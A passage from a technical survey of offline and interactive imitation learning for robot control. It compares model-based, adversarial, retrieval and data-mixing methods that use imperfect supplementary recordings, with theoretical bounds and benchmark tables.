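Poor data is therefore useful only if it covers the states the expert visits. When the data came from policies half as good, the Ant performed as well as before, but the HalfCheetah went from near-expert performance to not moving at all. The weaker HalfCheetah policies probably never ran fast enough for the model to learn what happens at the expert's speed. The return of the data poorly predicts such a collapse, so it is better to check directly whether the extra data covers the states in the demonstrations.

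Without the penalty, MILO generally did worse and its training was less stable, as Chang and colleagues show in learning curves for Hopper and Walker.

### Later model-based methods

*Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data* (Park and Yang, 2022) uses a similar method. Its discriminator takes only states as input, and a cloning loss is used for the actions. The expert-sample term in its bound is also linear in the horizon, but the model-error term requires data that covers every candidate policy, much more than MILO requires. Data rarely has this coverage, so the method adds a penalty in practice.

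Their experiments are useful because they vary the number of demonstrations. One set of extra data came from an agent that learned slowly and ended at about half the expert's return, and another came from a random policy, with a million steps in each. The scores below are averages over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, scaled so that the expert scores 1. The last column shows an adversarial method that trained in the real environment.

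| Expert trajectories | Expert-only cloning | Model from the learning agent's data | Model from random data | Adversarial imitation with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

With few demonstrations, a model learned from mediocre data gives much of the benefit of interacting with the environment. With 30 demonstrations, that model adds little, and one learned from random data does slightly worse than cloning. On HalfCheetah, the model learned from random data did worse than cloning even with three demonstrations (0.31 against 0.55). The cloned policies may also be weaker than they need to be, since weight decay greatly improved similar policies in the ValueDICE experiments.

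The starting states of the imagined episodes matter as much as the data. With three demonstrations, the method averaged 0.74 when these episodes began in states from the extra data, 0.42 when they began in expert states, and 0.24 from the task's normal starting point. Park and Yang attribute the differences to the model's low accuracy away from the extra data.

Unlike MILO's, their penalty is the largest next-state uncertainty predicted by any network in the ensemble. This uncertainty is also high for actions with truly random outcomes, however often those actions were recorded. In a laboratory where mugs slip, the penalty could therefore discourage a well-understood but slightly unreliable action.

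*Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a discriminator to judge the simulated data instead of penalising uncertainty. In the basic method, DMIL, the model's only real training data is the expert data. The discriminator compares the model's simulated steps with real expert steps, so it can detect both physically impossible steps and poor actions. Its output c gives each simulated sample a weight of 1/(1−c) in training both the policy and the model, so the model learns partly from its own predictions. The weights are derived in the same way as those in DWBC and have the same weakness, because even an obviously false sample never gets a weight below 1.

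DMIL still did well on small datasets. With 20,000 expert transitions for each of three walking robots, cloning averaged 45 on a scale where the expert scores about 100. Adding unfiltered simulated data raised the average to 48, while DMIL reached 97. On a real two-wheeled balancing robot, Zhang and colleagues trained on about 50 seconds of human control. The DMIL policy stayed upright for over 30 seconds, while the others soon fell over or raced forward.

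D2MIL, a version for supplementary data, adds a second discriminator that separates expert samples from the rest. With 1% of a benchmark's expert trajectories, some of them mixed into mediocre data, it beat DWBC, DemoDICE and ORIL on every task. The researchers caution that tasks with many state variables or only partly observed states may need a specially designed model.

### Models that work with images

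All of the models above except ORIL's critic take a short list of joint angles and speeds as input, and Chang and colleagues left images for future work. Recent methods handle images by compressing each observation into a short vector, called a latent state, and predicting how that vector changes.

*LUMOS* (2025) is the clearest evidence that practising in such a model works on a robot. It trained a latent model offline on unstructured play, in which people handle objects without a set task, with language descriptions for fewer than 1% of the data. The policy practised long sequences of movements in the model and was rewarded for matching the data over several steps. It beat earlier learning-based methods on a benchmark of long chains of manipulation tasks, and controlled a real robot from images and natural-language instructions without further training.

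*World4RL* (2025) shows that such a model may need little data. It simulates the environment with a diffusion model, the technique behind image generators, and improves a policy inside the simulation by reinforcement learning. Each task had 230 trajectories: 50 from an expert, 150 from a cloned policy and 30 from random actions. Overall, the method outperformed imitation learning, offline reinforcement learning and other world-model methods on six simulated manipulation tasks, with no further interaction with the environment. But the 150 cloned-policy trajectories had to be collected by running that policy, which visits the states where a clone goes wrong. A laboratory with 1,000 unrelated recordings might not do as well with the same method.

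Recordings without actions can also help train a model. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (Alles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) infers a hidden action from consecutive observations and aligns it with the real control signals in a small labelled set. A single dynamics model can then learn from both kinds of data, and offline reinforcement learning trains the policy. The mug robot's model could learn from videos of people hanging mugs as well as from the arm's own logs.

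Pessimism still has a drawback with larger models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Conservatism* that a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty avoids the poorly modelled regions around the expert's path, where a robot ends up after a disturbance. Because the recordings are fixed, the model never improves in those regions, so the policy never practises recovering from them.

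## Extra data when the learner can also interact with the environment

If a laboratory can run its robot arm during training, the learner can visit the regions it models badly, so the recordings are no longer its only source of information about the dynamics. These runs have no reward labels, so the learner still has to infer from the demonstrations what counts as good. Stored data now mostly helps by reducing the time needed on the robot, and the amount saved depends on where in the training loop the data is used.

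### What demonstrations and interaction each supply

MB-AIL, the algorithm in the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues on model-based adversarial imitation, handles the reward and the dynamics separately. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and store the transitions.
2. Update the reward so that the expert beats the policies tried so far. The update uses a no-regret method, which over many rounds does nearly as well as the best fixed reward chosen in hindsight.
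3. Keep every candidate model of the dynamics that explains the stored transitions almost as well as the best one.
4. Among the remaining models, find the model and policy that together promise the highest return under the current reward, and use that policy next.

After K rounds, the algorithm picks one of its K policies at random. Step 4 is optimistic, whereas MILO, which can't run the robot, is pessimistic. MILO avoids the rarely recorded sweep along the table, but MB-AIL tries it and, when the mug falls, drops the models that predicted success. This approach is suitable only if breaking a mug is acceptable.

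Scale the rewards so that the largest possible return is 1, and let ε be the gap to the expert that we will accept. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, MB-AIL needs about

N_E ≈ σ_E²·log|R|/ε² + log|R|/ε demonstrations, and

K ≈ σ²·D·log|P|/ε² episodes of interaction.

Here R is the set of candidate rewards and P the set of candidate dynamics models. σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return under the candidate reward that makes it largest, and σ² is the same quantity for the most variable policy the algorithm might choose. D measures roughly how many different situations the robot has to try before the remaining dynamics models make similar predictions about the rest. The horizon appears in neither formula. The algorithm uses the demonstrations to learn the reward and the interaction almost entirely to learn the dynamics.

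For a deterministic expert, cloning needs about log|Π|/ε demonstrations, where Π is the set of candidate policies, so MB-AIL needs fewer only if (1 + σ_E²/ε)·log|R| is below log|Π|. Suppose the operator always acts the same way but mugs sometimes slip, so that 90% of attempts succeed and the variance of the return is 0.09. The factor in brackets is then 1.9 at ε = 0.1 and 10 at ε = 0.01. The more precisely we want to match the operator, the simpler the reward has to be for adversarial imitation to need fewer demonstrations than cloning. This is because adversarial imitation has to match how often the mug ends up in each place, which is hard to estimate from a few recordings of a slippery task, while cloning only has to copy the operator's actions.

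Li and colleagues also construct tasks on which any algorithm needs at least about σ_E²/ε² demonstrations and σ²·(log|P|)²·e^(−N_E)/ε² episodes. MB-AIL comes within logarithmic factors of the episode bound when demonstrations are scarce. But ten demonstrations shrink that bound about 22,000-fold compared with none, while the number of episodes MB-AIL requires stays the same, so the near-optimality result applies only to learners with almost no demonstrations.

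MB-AIL begins with an empty set of transitions. A laboratory could load its 1,000 recordings into that set before the first round, since they measure the same dynamics. Unlike in the offline case, the recordings wouldn't have to cover everything the operator does, because the arm can collect the missing transitions. They would reduce the number of episodes needed on the robot but not the number of demonstrations, since a novice's recording doesn't show what the operator was aiming for.

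In tests on three simulated robots, each method had 64 demonstrations. OPT-AIL is a recent adversarial method without a dynamics model.

| Robot | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps used, OPT-AIL | Steps used, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
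| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

The savings in interaction are large and consistent, but the cloning scores look too low. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) added random actions to the same kind of test because plain cloning can otherwise match the expert with 64 demonstrations.

Li and colleagues also tested whether rewards are simpler to learn than policies. On the Walker, halving the width of the reward network hardly changed the return, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 reduced the return from 4,170 to 705. I wouldn't give this result much weight, because Ren and colleagues use policy networks with two layers of 256 units throughout, and theirs learn to walk.

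### Reusing the learner's own earlier runs

Each reward update compares the expert with the current policy, so in principle it needs fresh runs every time. Older runs still provide valid transitions for fitting the dynamics, but their visit frequencies are out of date because they describe an earlier policy.

Most practical systems reuse old runs anyway. This replaces the current policy's return in the objective with the average return of the last N policies, so the reward corrects for their average behaviour instead of the current policy's. Suppose the operator never presses the mug against the table edge, and the learner's last five versions did so in 0%, 0%, 0%, 20% and 30% of their steps. With fresh data, the reward for pressing would fall in proportion to the latest version's 30%. Pooling all five versions makes it fall in proportion to their 10% average instead, so the correction to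 a new error is a third of the size it should be.

Reweighting the old samples would remove this bias but make the estimates very noisy. In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) prove that the learner can converge without reweighting. Over K updates, it can reuse data from its most recent policies as long as the number of those policies grows more slowly than √K. For example, it could use the last K^0.4 policies, which is about 40 when K is 10,000.

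The proof works because the policy changes slowly. Each update multiplies the probability of an action by an exponential of its estimated value, with a step size that shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the total number of updates. With five possible actions and 10,000 updates, no single update changes an action's probability in any state by more than about 2%. Policies N updates apart then differ by at most about N/√K, which approaches zero as K increases if N grows more slowly than √K. Larger steps improve the policy faster but make old data outdated sooner. Chen and colleagues find that the benefit of the extra samples outweighs the remaining bias. They assume unlimited demonstrations and a task small enough to list its states, with an extension to linear models.

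This result doesn't cover the 1,000 novice recordings, because nothing limits how far a novice's behaviour is from the current policy's. If those recordings replaced the learner's own runs, the reward would keep penalizing mistakes that the arm isn't making. They are better used to train the dynamics model, or in one of the ways described below.

### Mixing expert data into the learner's practice

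Once the reward is set, the learner has to find a policy that does well under it. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and usually the most demanding part of adversarial imitation. If each of 20 steps offers two choices and only one of the roughly one million possible sequences earns a reward, in the worst case the learner must try them all. It may then have to search again when the reward changes.

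Ren and colleagues point out that much of this search is wasted. The reward only has to be higher for the expert than for the learner, so some other policy may score higher than the expert. Suppose the current reward is high when the gripper is near the rack. The operator spends 50 steps there, but a policy that hovers by the rack for 190 steps scores best. The learner therefore spends its time learning to hover, and then the reward changes to penalise hovering.

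Their theorem says that the learner can stop well short of the best policy. It only has to keep up with the expert, on average, under the rewards that come up in training:

gap ≤ (average shortfall against the expert) + H·(average regret of the reward updates).

The average gap under the true reward is at most the average gap under the worst fixed reward. If the reward updates have low regret, that worst-case average is only slightly larger than the average gap under the rewards actually chosen, which the learner has kept small. The difference shrinks toward zero as the number of reward updates grows.

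A learner that sees expert data while it practises has examples of the states worth reaching. Ren and colleagues propose two algorithms that use expert data this way. HyPE adds a batch of expert trajectories to every batch of its own runs and fits the value function to both. HyPER fits a dynamics model to the same mixture and practises inside the model, starting its imagined episodes in expert states. It needs the real robot only to check how the current policy performs. The guarantees for both algorithms assume that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose, and HyPE's also depends on strong technical conditions on the task. HyPER's guarantee includes a term for model error that grows as H², where H is the episode length.

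On four simulated robots with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, both algorithms approached the expert's return in fewer steps than the alternatives, and the gap was larger on harder robots. HyPER had 150,000 steps of interaction, while the model-free methods had a million.

In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to cross a large maze. Every earlier interactive method scored zero. HyPE scored above zero but below plain cloning, and beat cloning only when Ren and colleagues also let it start episodes in recorded states. HyPER beat cloning without these resets, and reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. The "expert" data was the whole benchmark dataset, from which the robot has to combine pieces of different routes, so this experiment is closer to learning from supplementary data than the label "expert" suggests.

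HyPER works less well when it has little data about the dynamics. With five demonstrations instead of 64 it did rather poorly, and Ren and colleagues suspect that its model was inaccurate. In the maze they pretrained the model on 80,000 recorded steps, because 10,000 or 25,000 left parts of the maze almost unvisited. A laboratory with few demonstrations and many mediocre recordings could pretrain its model the same way, though Ren and colleagues didn't test that combination.

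### Starting episodes from stored states

Practice goes faster when some episodes start partway through the task. FILTER, a 2023 method, starts the learner's episodes in states from the demonstrations, so the learner can practise hanging a mug before it has learned to pick one up. This can replace an exponential search with a polynomial one. Starting from these states requires a simulator, or a person who puts the arm and the mug in place each time.

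Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study learners that can't copy the expert exactly. The operator may see a mug start to slip before the arm's camera shows it, or a robot's joints may not bend like a person's. Expert states can then be bad places to practise, because the robot may be unable to reach them by itself or to finish from them as the expert would. An operator who can catch a slipping mug can approach it quickly, but an arm that can't may do best with a slow approach, and the novices' recordings include slow approaches.

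Their algorithm, GUITAR, starts episodes from a mixture of expert and other stored states. It works backwards from the last time step, choosing at each step the actions that do best given what the policy will do afterwards. With unlimited demonstrations, its gap to the expert is at most about

H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R|/n),

where ε is the error of the policy search and n the number of reward updates. More practice shrinks both of these terms. It can't shrink ε_Π, which measures how much improvement the robot's limitations rule out. In each starting state, compare the best possible action with what the best available policy would do, average the difference over the starting states, and take the worst case over all rewards and policies. The bound is linear in the horizon if ε_Π is a small constant, but ε_Π can be as large as H, and then the bound is worthless. Some assumption of this kind is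 unavoidable. Without one, a learner may need exponentially many interactions even if it can ask how good each action would be for the expert.

The best starting states are those that the best playable policy would visit, meaning the policy within the robot's abilities that comes closest to the expert. Nobody knows that policy in advance. Stored data can stand in for it if the data covers its states, and the measure of this is

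C_B = the largest value of d*(s)/d^B(s),

where d* is how often the best playable policy visits a state and d^B how often the stored data does. It resembles the coverage coefficient in the ISW-BC bound, except that it concerns what the robot could do instead of what the expert did. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that extra starting states improve the guarantee if C_B is small enough for the amounts of expert and stored data.

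Starting only from the operator's states gives an infinite ratio if the slow approach never appears in the demonstrations. If the mug laboratory's 200,000 other samples are added to the 2,000 expert ones, the extra data makes up 200,000/202,000 of the mixture. With a C_B of 50, the ratio for the mixture is then at most 50 × 202,000/200,000 = 50.5. The stored data isn't used to learn the reward, so a clumsy recording can waste some practice but can't give the arm a wrong goal.

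A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze after a wall had closed the expert's route. GUITAR, which started the robot from states that the best playable policy visits, was the only interactive method that solved the maze. In a milder version, where the robot ran out of time before the second half of the maze, GUITAR learned faster than FILTER. The researchers also changed the limb lengths and joint ranges of other robots. FILTER could not run on these robots because it would have had to put them in poses that their bodies don't allow. GUITAR learned faster than a method that always started from the beginning. Cloning did badly in all of these settings, even with the extra data.

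All of these experiments drew the stored states from the best playable policy itself, an ideal case in which there would be little need for imitation. They show that expert states can be the wrong place to start, but they provide little evidence about how bad the recordings can be before they stop helping. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues consider stored data from a weaker policy in an appendix. Park and Yang's result with imagined episodes suggests that states from mediocre data can be useful starting points.

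### Why a cloned policy gets worse when adversarial training starts

Several groups have cloned the demonstrations first and then tried to improve the policy with adversarial training. They gained almost nothing, because the cloned policy deteriorates in the first adversarial rounds.

In *OLLIE*, Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) pretrained policies with DWBC, ISW-BC and another offline method, then continued training with GAIL. All of the policies got worse at first. The researchers traced the drop to GAIL's discriminator, which still had random weights and so rewarded arbitrary behaviour, and the good pretrained policies lost what they had learned. When they ran each pretrained policy for more than 100 episodes and trained the discriminator on those runs before continuing, the drop went away. However, this remedy uses many episodes, and the reason for pretraining was to save them.

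Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, put the same diagnosis into a bound. After K rounds, the gap to the expert splits into a policy error, a reward error, and terms for limited demonstrations and imperfect optimisation. The policy error depends on how far the initial policy is from the expert's, and cloning reduces it. The reward error is

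(1/K)·[(expert's lead under the true reward) − (expert's lead under the initial reward)],

where the lead is over the initial policy. If the operator beats the clone by 80 steps but a random initial reward rates the clone 10 steps higher, the bracket is 90. Cloning doesn't touch the initial reward.

I don't think the bound supports Xu and colleagues' claim that this is the dominant error. The reward error is at most 2H/K, which is 4 steps for the mug robot after 100 rounds. With ten demonstrations, the term for limited demonstrations exceeds the maximum return of 200 once the task has more than about ten state-action pairs. Yue and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the initial reward matters.

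The remedy in the 2026 paper, CoPT-AIL, is very cheap. It clones the expert once and uses log π(a|s), the clone's log-probability of each action, as the initial reward. The justification assumes that the expert chooses actions with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so that better actions are more likely but none is impossible. Q and V are the value functions of this slightly random expert, and Q(s,a) is the reward r(s,a) plus the expected V of the next state s'. Taking logarithms gives

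log π^E(a|s) = r(s,a) − V(s) + E[V(s')].

Over an episode, each +V(s') cancels the −V of the next step, as in ValueDICE's trick, leaving only −V of the starting state. This shifts every policy's return by the same constant, so using log π^E as the reward gives exactly the same ranking of policies as the true reward.

A cloned policy drifts off course when it runs, but its log-probabilities are still accurate near the demonstrated states, so they can serve as a reward. They also give some guidance in states farther from the demonstrations. In the tabular case with five actions, a clone of a deterministic operator gives a reward of log 1 = 0 for each correct step on the operator's path and log 0.2 = −1.6 for any action in an unfamiliar state, so a robot arm that has drifted two centimetres to the left gets more reward by returning to the path.

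With this initial reward, the bound on the reward error is proportional to C/(K·N_E), where C is the largest ratio of the clone's visits to the expert's in any state. With enough demonstrations, this bound is tighter than the one for standard adversarial imitation. But C is large exactly when the clone visits states the expert almost never visits, so the guarantee is weakest for the clones that most need improvement.

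The tests used eight simulated control tasks with three random seeds. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as HyPE, FILTER and the other baselines on every task, and on four of them it came close to the expert with far fewer interactions. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as starting from scratch, and less stable on two tasks. Because CoPT-AIL uses no supplementary data, Xu and colleagues gave the OLLIE baseline an empty supplementary set to keep the comparison fair, so these results don't show which of the two methods is better when supplementary data is available.

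### A matching discriminator from supplementary data

OLLIE uses the extra recordings to build both the policy and the discriminator before any interaction. Its offline stage solves the DemoDICE problem with α = 0, so it aims at the expert's distribution without the extra pull towards the pool. It also avoids DemoDICE's biased gradients. The trouble there was an exponential applied to a single recorded next state. Yue and colleagues replace the exponential with an equivalent maximisation,

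exp(A − 1) = max over y of (A·y − y·log y),

in which the advantage A appears only linearly, so one next state per sample is enough for an unbiased estimate. A network learns y(s,a) for each state and action and averages over outcomes as it does so. In the askew-mug example, it should learn that flicks usually fail, provided the pool has several similar attempts of each kind. The price is a game between two networks in place of a single minimisation.

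The trained y is the ratio of the new policy's distribution to the pool's, and weighted cloning with y as the weight produces the policy. The classifier that supplied the rewards already gives the distribution ratio w. GAIL's ideal discriminator, written as the probability that a sample came from the learner, is d^π/(d^π + d^E). Dividing through by the pool's distribution gives

D = y/(y + w).

Both y and w are already available, so the discriminator takes no extra work. Where y equals w, the policy already matches the expert and D is 0.5. Where y is 5 and w is 2.5, the policy goes there twice as often as the expert, so D is 0.67 and GAIL initially discourages those visits.

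Yue and colleagues first tested the offline stage alone, using 1,000 imperfect trajectories per task, plus one expert trajectory for the walking robots or ten for the robot hand. The table shows average scores over four walking robots for each quality of extra data, and over eight datasets for the hand. An expert scores about 100.

| Extra data | Score of the extra data | Expert-only clone | Pooled clone | ISW-BC | OLLIE |
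|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, random | 3 | 3 | 10 | 39 | 56 |
| Walking, early training log | 12 | 3 | 25 | 74 | 75 |
| Walking, mediocre | 57 | 3 | 29 | 68 | 89 |
| Walking, mediocre and expert | 78 | 3 | 57 | 94 | 117 |
| Robot hand | 9 | 12 | 1 | 14 | 46 |

OLLIE scored best in 20 of the 24 settings. Even with random recordings as the extra data, it scored 56, while the expert-only clone scored 3. The pooled clones scored suspiciously low on mediocre data, at about half the score of the recordings they copied, whereas a clone of similar data scored 60 or more in the DILO experiments. Some of OLLIE's lead over other cloning methods may therefore come from how Yue and colleagues trained the baselines.

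OLLIE's policies didn't deteriorate when training continued in the environment, and they often reached expert level within 10 episodes, which the mug laboratory could run in a morning. On two robot-arm tasks with camera images, GAIL failed when trained from scratch but worked when initialized with OLLIE. GAIL still needs new runs for every update, which Yue and colleagues list as a limitation. Reusing recent runs, as Chen and colleagues do, is an obvious thing to try.

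### Adapting during use

RAIL, whose offline stage uses a classifier with an extra density term, also keeps learning after deployment. Yoon and Seo want a robot to adapt to changing conditions without the exploration that reinforcement learning involves, so they treat its own recent experience as another supplementary dataset.

At each step, RAIL computes κ(s), the average of the state's estimated density in the expert data and in the supplementary data. If κ stays below 0.4 for more than 20 steps, RAIL treats the robot's states as unfamiliar and starts learning. It then updates the classifier, using the demonstrations as positives and the new experience as negatives, each weighted by its κ. Finally, it clones its own recent actions with the usual weights, c/(1 − c). The supplementary data therefore also helps determine which states count as familiar, so a broader supplementary dataset triggers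 learning less often.

Yoon and Seo weight by κ to make updates smaller in states far from the training data, but this weighting seems to work against that purpose. The loss is smallest when c/(1 − c) equals d^E/(κ·d^X), where d^X is the distribution of the new experience, so a small κ increases a sample's weight in cloning. The threshold of 0.4 also needs care because κ is a density, whose size depends on the units and the number of state variables. Yoon and Seo chose 0.4 by grid search.

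The experiments for this stage used four simulated robots with random noise added to the states, and every method started from RAIL's offline policy. RAIL improved the most. Plain cloning of the robot's own experience made the policy much worse, because cloning treats every mistake as a demonstration. RAIL did better when it waited for the alarm before learning than when it learned all the time, and waiting also cut training time by about 54%.

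GAIL also improved, but less, and its training was less stable. The comparison may be unfair to GAIL because it started with RAIL's classifier, which had learned to distinguish expert data from supplementary data rather than from the current policy's data. This kind of mismatch made pretrained policies lose what they had learned in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

RAIL can also reinforce only actions the robot already takes. If the arm never steers right after drifting left, RAIL has no such correction to copy, however the classifier weights the samples. GAIL and the other reinforcement learning methods can discover the correction by trying it.

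## Selecting from large robot datasets

All the extra recordings so far came from the laboratory's own arm doing roughly the same task. Open X-Embodiment, the largest public collection of robot manipulation data, pools more than 60 datasets from different robotics groups, with over two million trajectories from many kinds of robot. Probably none of it was recorded with the mug laboratory's arm, rack and camera, but much of it shows a robot arm grasping an object.

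A classifier that separates expert from non-expert data is poorly suited to selecting from large robot datasets. Even the exact ratio of the expert distribution to the dataset distribution is 0 for any state the expert demonstrations never visit, including everything another robot's camera sees. A group that wants one policy for many tasks also has no single expert set to use as positives.

### Why equal weighting favours the common behaviour

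Pooling everything with equal weights fails for a reason that Parekh and colleagues derive in a few lines. Suppose behaviour i makes up a share ρ_i of the samples. The cloning loss is then

L = Σ_i ρ_i·L_i,

where L_i is the average KL divergence between the demonstrated behaviour i and the policy. If behaviour i chooses actions around θ_i·s and the policy has a single parameter θ, each L_i is proportional to (θ_i − θ)², provided the states have the same scale. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = Σ_i ρ_i·θ_i, the weighted average from the section on pooling. With 20 demonstrations of pulling a drawer (θ_i = 1) and 10 of pushing a slider (θ_i = −1), the policy ends up at 0.33 and does neither properly.

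A neural network can represent both behaviours at once, so Parekh and colleagues add a bound that doesn't depend on this simple policy. No term in the sum is negative, so L_i is at most L/ρ_i. If training stops at a loss of 0.05, the error on a behaviour with 43% of the data is at most 0.12, but the error on one with 14% can be 0.35. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned the rare behaviours.

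One experiment tested the effect of uneven data on a simulated arm that picks up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. One dataset had 21 demonstrations for each region. Three others, also with 63 in total, had 9 for one region and 27 for each of the other two. Over ten repetitions, success in the region with only 9 demonstrations fell significantly in all three cases. Repeating those 9 until the shares were equal worked about as well as using the balanced dataset, except on the right, where a switch often blocks the arm and nine demonstrations don't show enough ways around it.

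### Retrieval

Retrieval suits a laboratory with one task, a few demonstrations of it and access to a large collection. Xie, Chand and colleagues (2025), in *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, use this procedure:

1. Train an autoencoder that compresses each observation and action into a vector of 16 or 32 numbers, so that similar situations lie close together.
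2. For each vector in the collection, estimate how densely the demonstrations surround it and how densely the rest of the collection does. Each density is a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the data.
3. Divide the demonstrations' density by the collection's, and fetch the samples with the highest ratios.
4. Clone the demonstrations and the fetched samples together, with each group supplying half of the loss.

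This is the distribution ratio computed without a classifier, which is feasible because the autoencoder has already reduced the dimension.

Older retrieval methods fetch the samples closest to any demonstration sample. Xie and colleagues show that this amounts to estimating the density of the demonstrations with infinitely narrow bumps and not dividing by the density of the collection. Without the division, these methods fetch too much of whatever is common in the collection. Suppose the demonstrations are half grasping and half hanging, while the collection has nine grasping samples for every hanging sample, all equally close to the demonstrations. Fetching by distance then returns nine grasping samples for every hanging sample. In a simulated task with a mug and a pudding, about 40% of the samples fetched this way came from the start of a recording, where most tasks look alike.

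The real-robot test used a small arm at a toy kitchen sink and 130,000 recorded steps from a public dataset with similar sinks. None of the three test tasks occurs in that dataset. The table shows how many of 20 trials succeeded.

| Training data | Corn onto plate (5 demonstrations) | Carrot into sink (10) | Eggplant into bowl, bowl into rack (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 4 | 2 | 2 |
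| Fetched by distance | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Fetched by distance, vectors from short action sequences | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Fetched by distance, vectors from image motion | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Fetched by ratio | 9 | 14 | 11 |

The ratio method succeeded in 34 of 60 trials, compared with 13 for the plain distance method. The comparison is fair because both methods use the same vectors. It is less clear that the division explains the improvement. When the researchers removed it in simulation, success on a nut-placing task dropped from 84% to 61%, but the average over five other tasks barely changed (70.0% to 69.6%). On those tasks, the smoother density estimate must account for most of the gain.

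Fetching the wrong data can be worse than fetching none. Using vectors from image motion to choose the data lowered success on a simulated soup-and-cheese task to 37%, from 58% with the demonstrations alone. The amount fetched also matters. In the nut-placing task, the collection had 400 trajectories, half of which put the nut on the wrong peg. Success rose from 1% with ten demonstrations alone to 71% when 20% of the collection was fetched, 84% at 30%, and 88% at 50%. It fell to 54% at 60%, because fetching more than half the collection necessarily includes wrong-peg trajectories. In a real collection nobody knows where this threshold is, and Xie and colleagues set the amount by experiment.

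Because single steps can look alike in otherwise very different tasks, *STRAP* (2024) matches whole stretches of movement. It cuts the demonstrations into short segments, encodes the images with a pretrained vision model, and searches the long recordings for the stretches that match best. It compares them using dynamic time warping, which aligns sequences that run at different speeds, so a novice's recording can match the operator's even if the novice takes twice as long to grasp a mug. The policy then trains on the demonstrations and the matched stretches.

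Which kind of similarity matters depends on the task, as the corn and carrot columns suggest. *COLLAGE* (Kumar, Dass et al., 2025) therefore retrieves a separate subset for each kind, such as appearance, shape or language, instead of choosing one in advance. It trains a policy on each subset, then weights the subset by how well that policy predicts the actions in the target demonstrations. In relative terms, its success rate was 57% higher than the best baseline's on six real tasks and 11% higher on ten simulated tasks.

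### Weighting whole sources

A group training a general-purpose policy has no target demonstrations to match, since it wants the policy to cope with tasks that nobody has chosen yet. It can still decide how much to draw from each source, and experts have usually done so by intuition. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, automate the choice in four stages:

1. Rescale each source's actions to the same mean and spread, then sort them into bins so that the policy predicts a category instead of a number.
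2. Train a reference policy on all the data, with each source weighted by its size. Keep the last version that hasn't overfitted any source, judged on held-out recordings.
3. Train a second policy together with a set of source weights. At every step, raise the weights of the sources where this policy's loss exceeds the reference's by the most, then update the policy with the new weights.
4. Average the weights over the whole of stage 3 and train the final policy with them.

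*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) explains the reference policy with an example. One source is so noisy that no policy can get its loss below 0.90, and both the reference and a second policy have already reached that limit. On another source, the reference has a loss of 0.50 and the second policy 0.60. Giving more weight to the source with the highest loss would focus training on noise. The second policy's excess loss over the reference is 0 on the noisy source and 0.10 on the other, so weighting by the excess favors the source where the policy can still improve.

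The rescaling in stage 1 is just as necessary. Hejna and colleagues mixed a normal source with one whose actions were random. When they only scaled the normal actions to the range from −1 to 1, the random source received 94% of the weight. After they matched mean and spread, it received 16%.

The main Re-Mix experiment used 350,000 demonstrations from 11 datasets in Open X-Embodiment and tested policies on two robot arms in the researchers' laboratory. Policies trained only on the shared data failed there, so every mixture also included 25 local demonstrations for each of three tasks, at a weight of 5%. Each test task had ten trials and differed from the local demonstrations in its objects, positions or movements. Policies trained with Re-Mix's weights had a success rate 38 percentage points higher than those trained with size-proportional weights, and 32 points higher than those trained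 with weights chosen by experts.

Re-Mix cut the share of a large, autonomously collected robot dataset from 25% to 12%, which seems sensible. It also raised the share of a small dataset called Toto from 3% to 16%. Hejna and colleagues suspect that Toto's unusual action distribution made it hard to fit, which they don't consider a good reason to favour it. The increase may have helped by luck, since one test task was flipping a bowl and Toto contains similar pouring movements.

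Re-Mix made no notable difference on the 32 scenes of a single, more uniform dataset. The weights mattered more when the researchers kept only a quarter of the data. On the 11 datasets, performance then fell by 2.5 points with Re-Mix and by more than 10 with the expert weights.

Re-Mix needs two extra training runs on the whole dataset. Sima and colleagues run the search with small policies of 15 million parameters and reuse the weights for larger ones. This takes 11 hours of processor time, compared with 192 for a search at the scale of a 7-billion-parameter policy. They tested it on 9,500 real episodes of seven tasks, half of which show table wiping:

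| How the sources were weighted | Average success | Success on the worst task |
|---|---|---|
| By size | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Equally | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| By hand | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| Re-Mix | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |

The last two methods perform equally well within the margin of error, so the benefit is in using fewer resources. ProMix also includes a term that discourages putting all the weight on a few sources. Without it, success on the worst task fell to 48.7%, lower than with equal weights. The trials involved five makes of robot, but the paper doesn't describe the physical set-ups, so some caution is needed with the exact figures.

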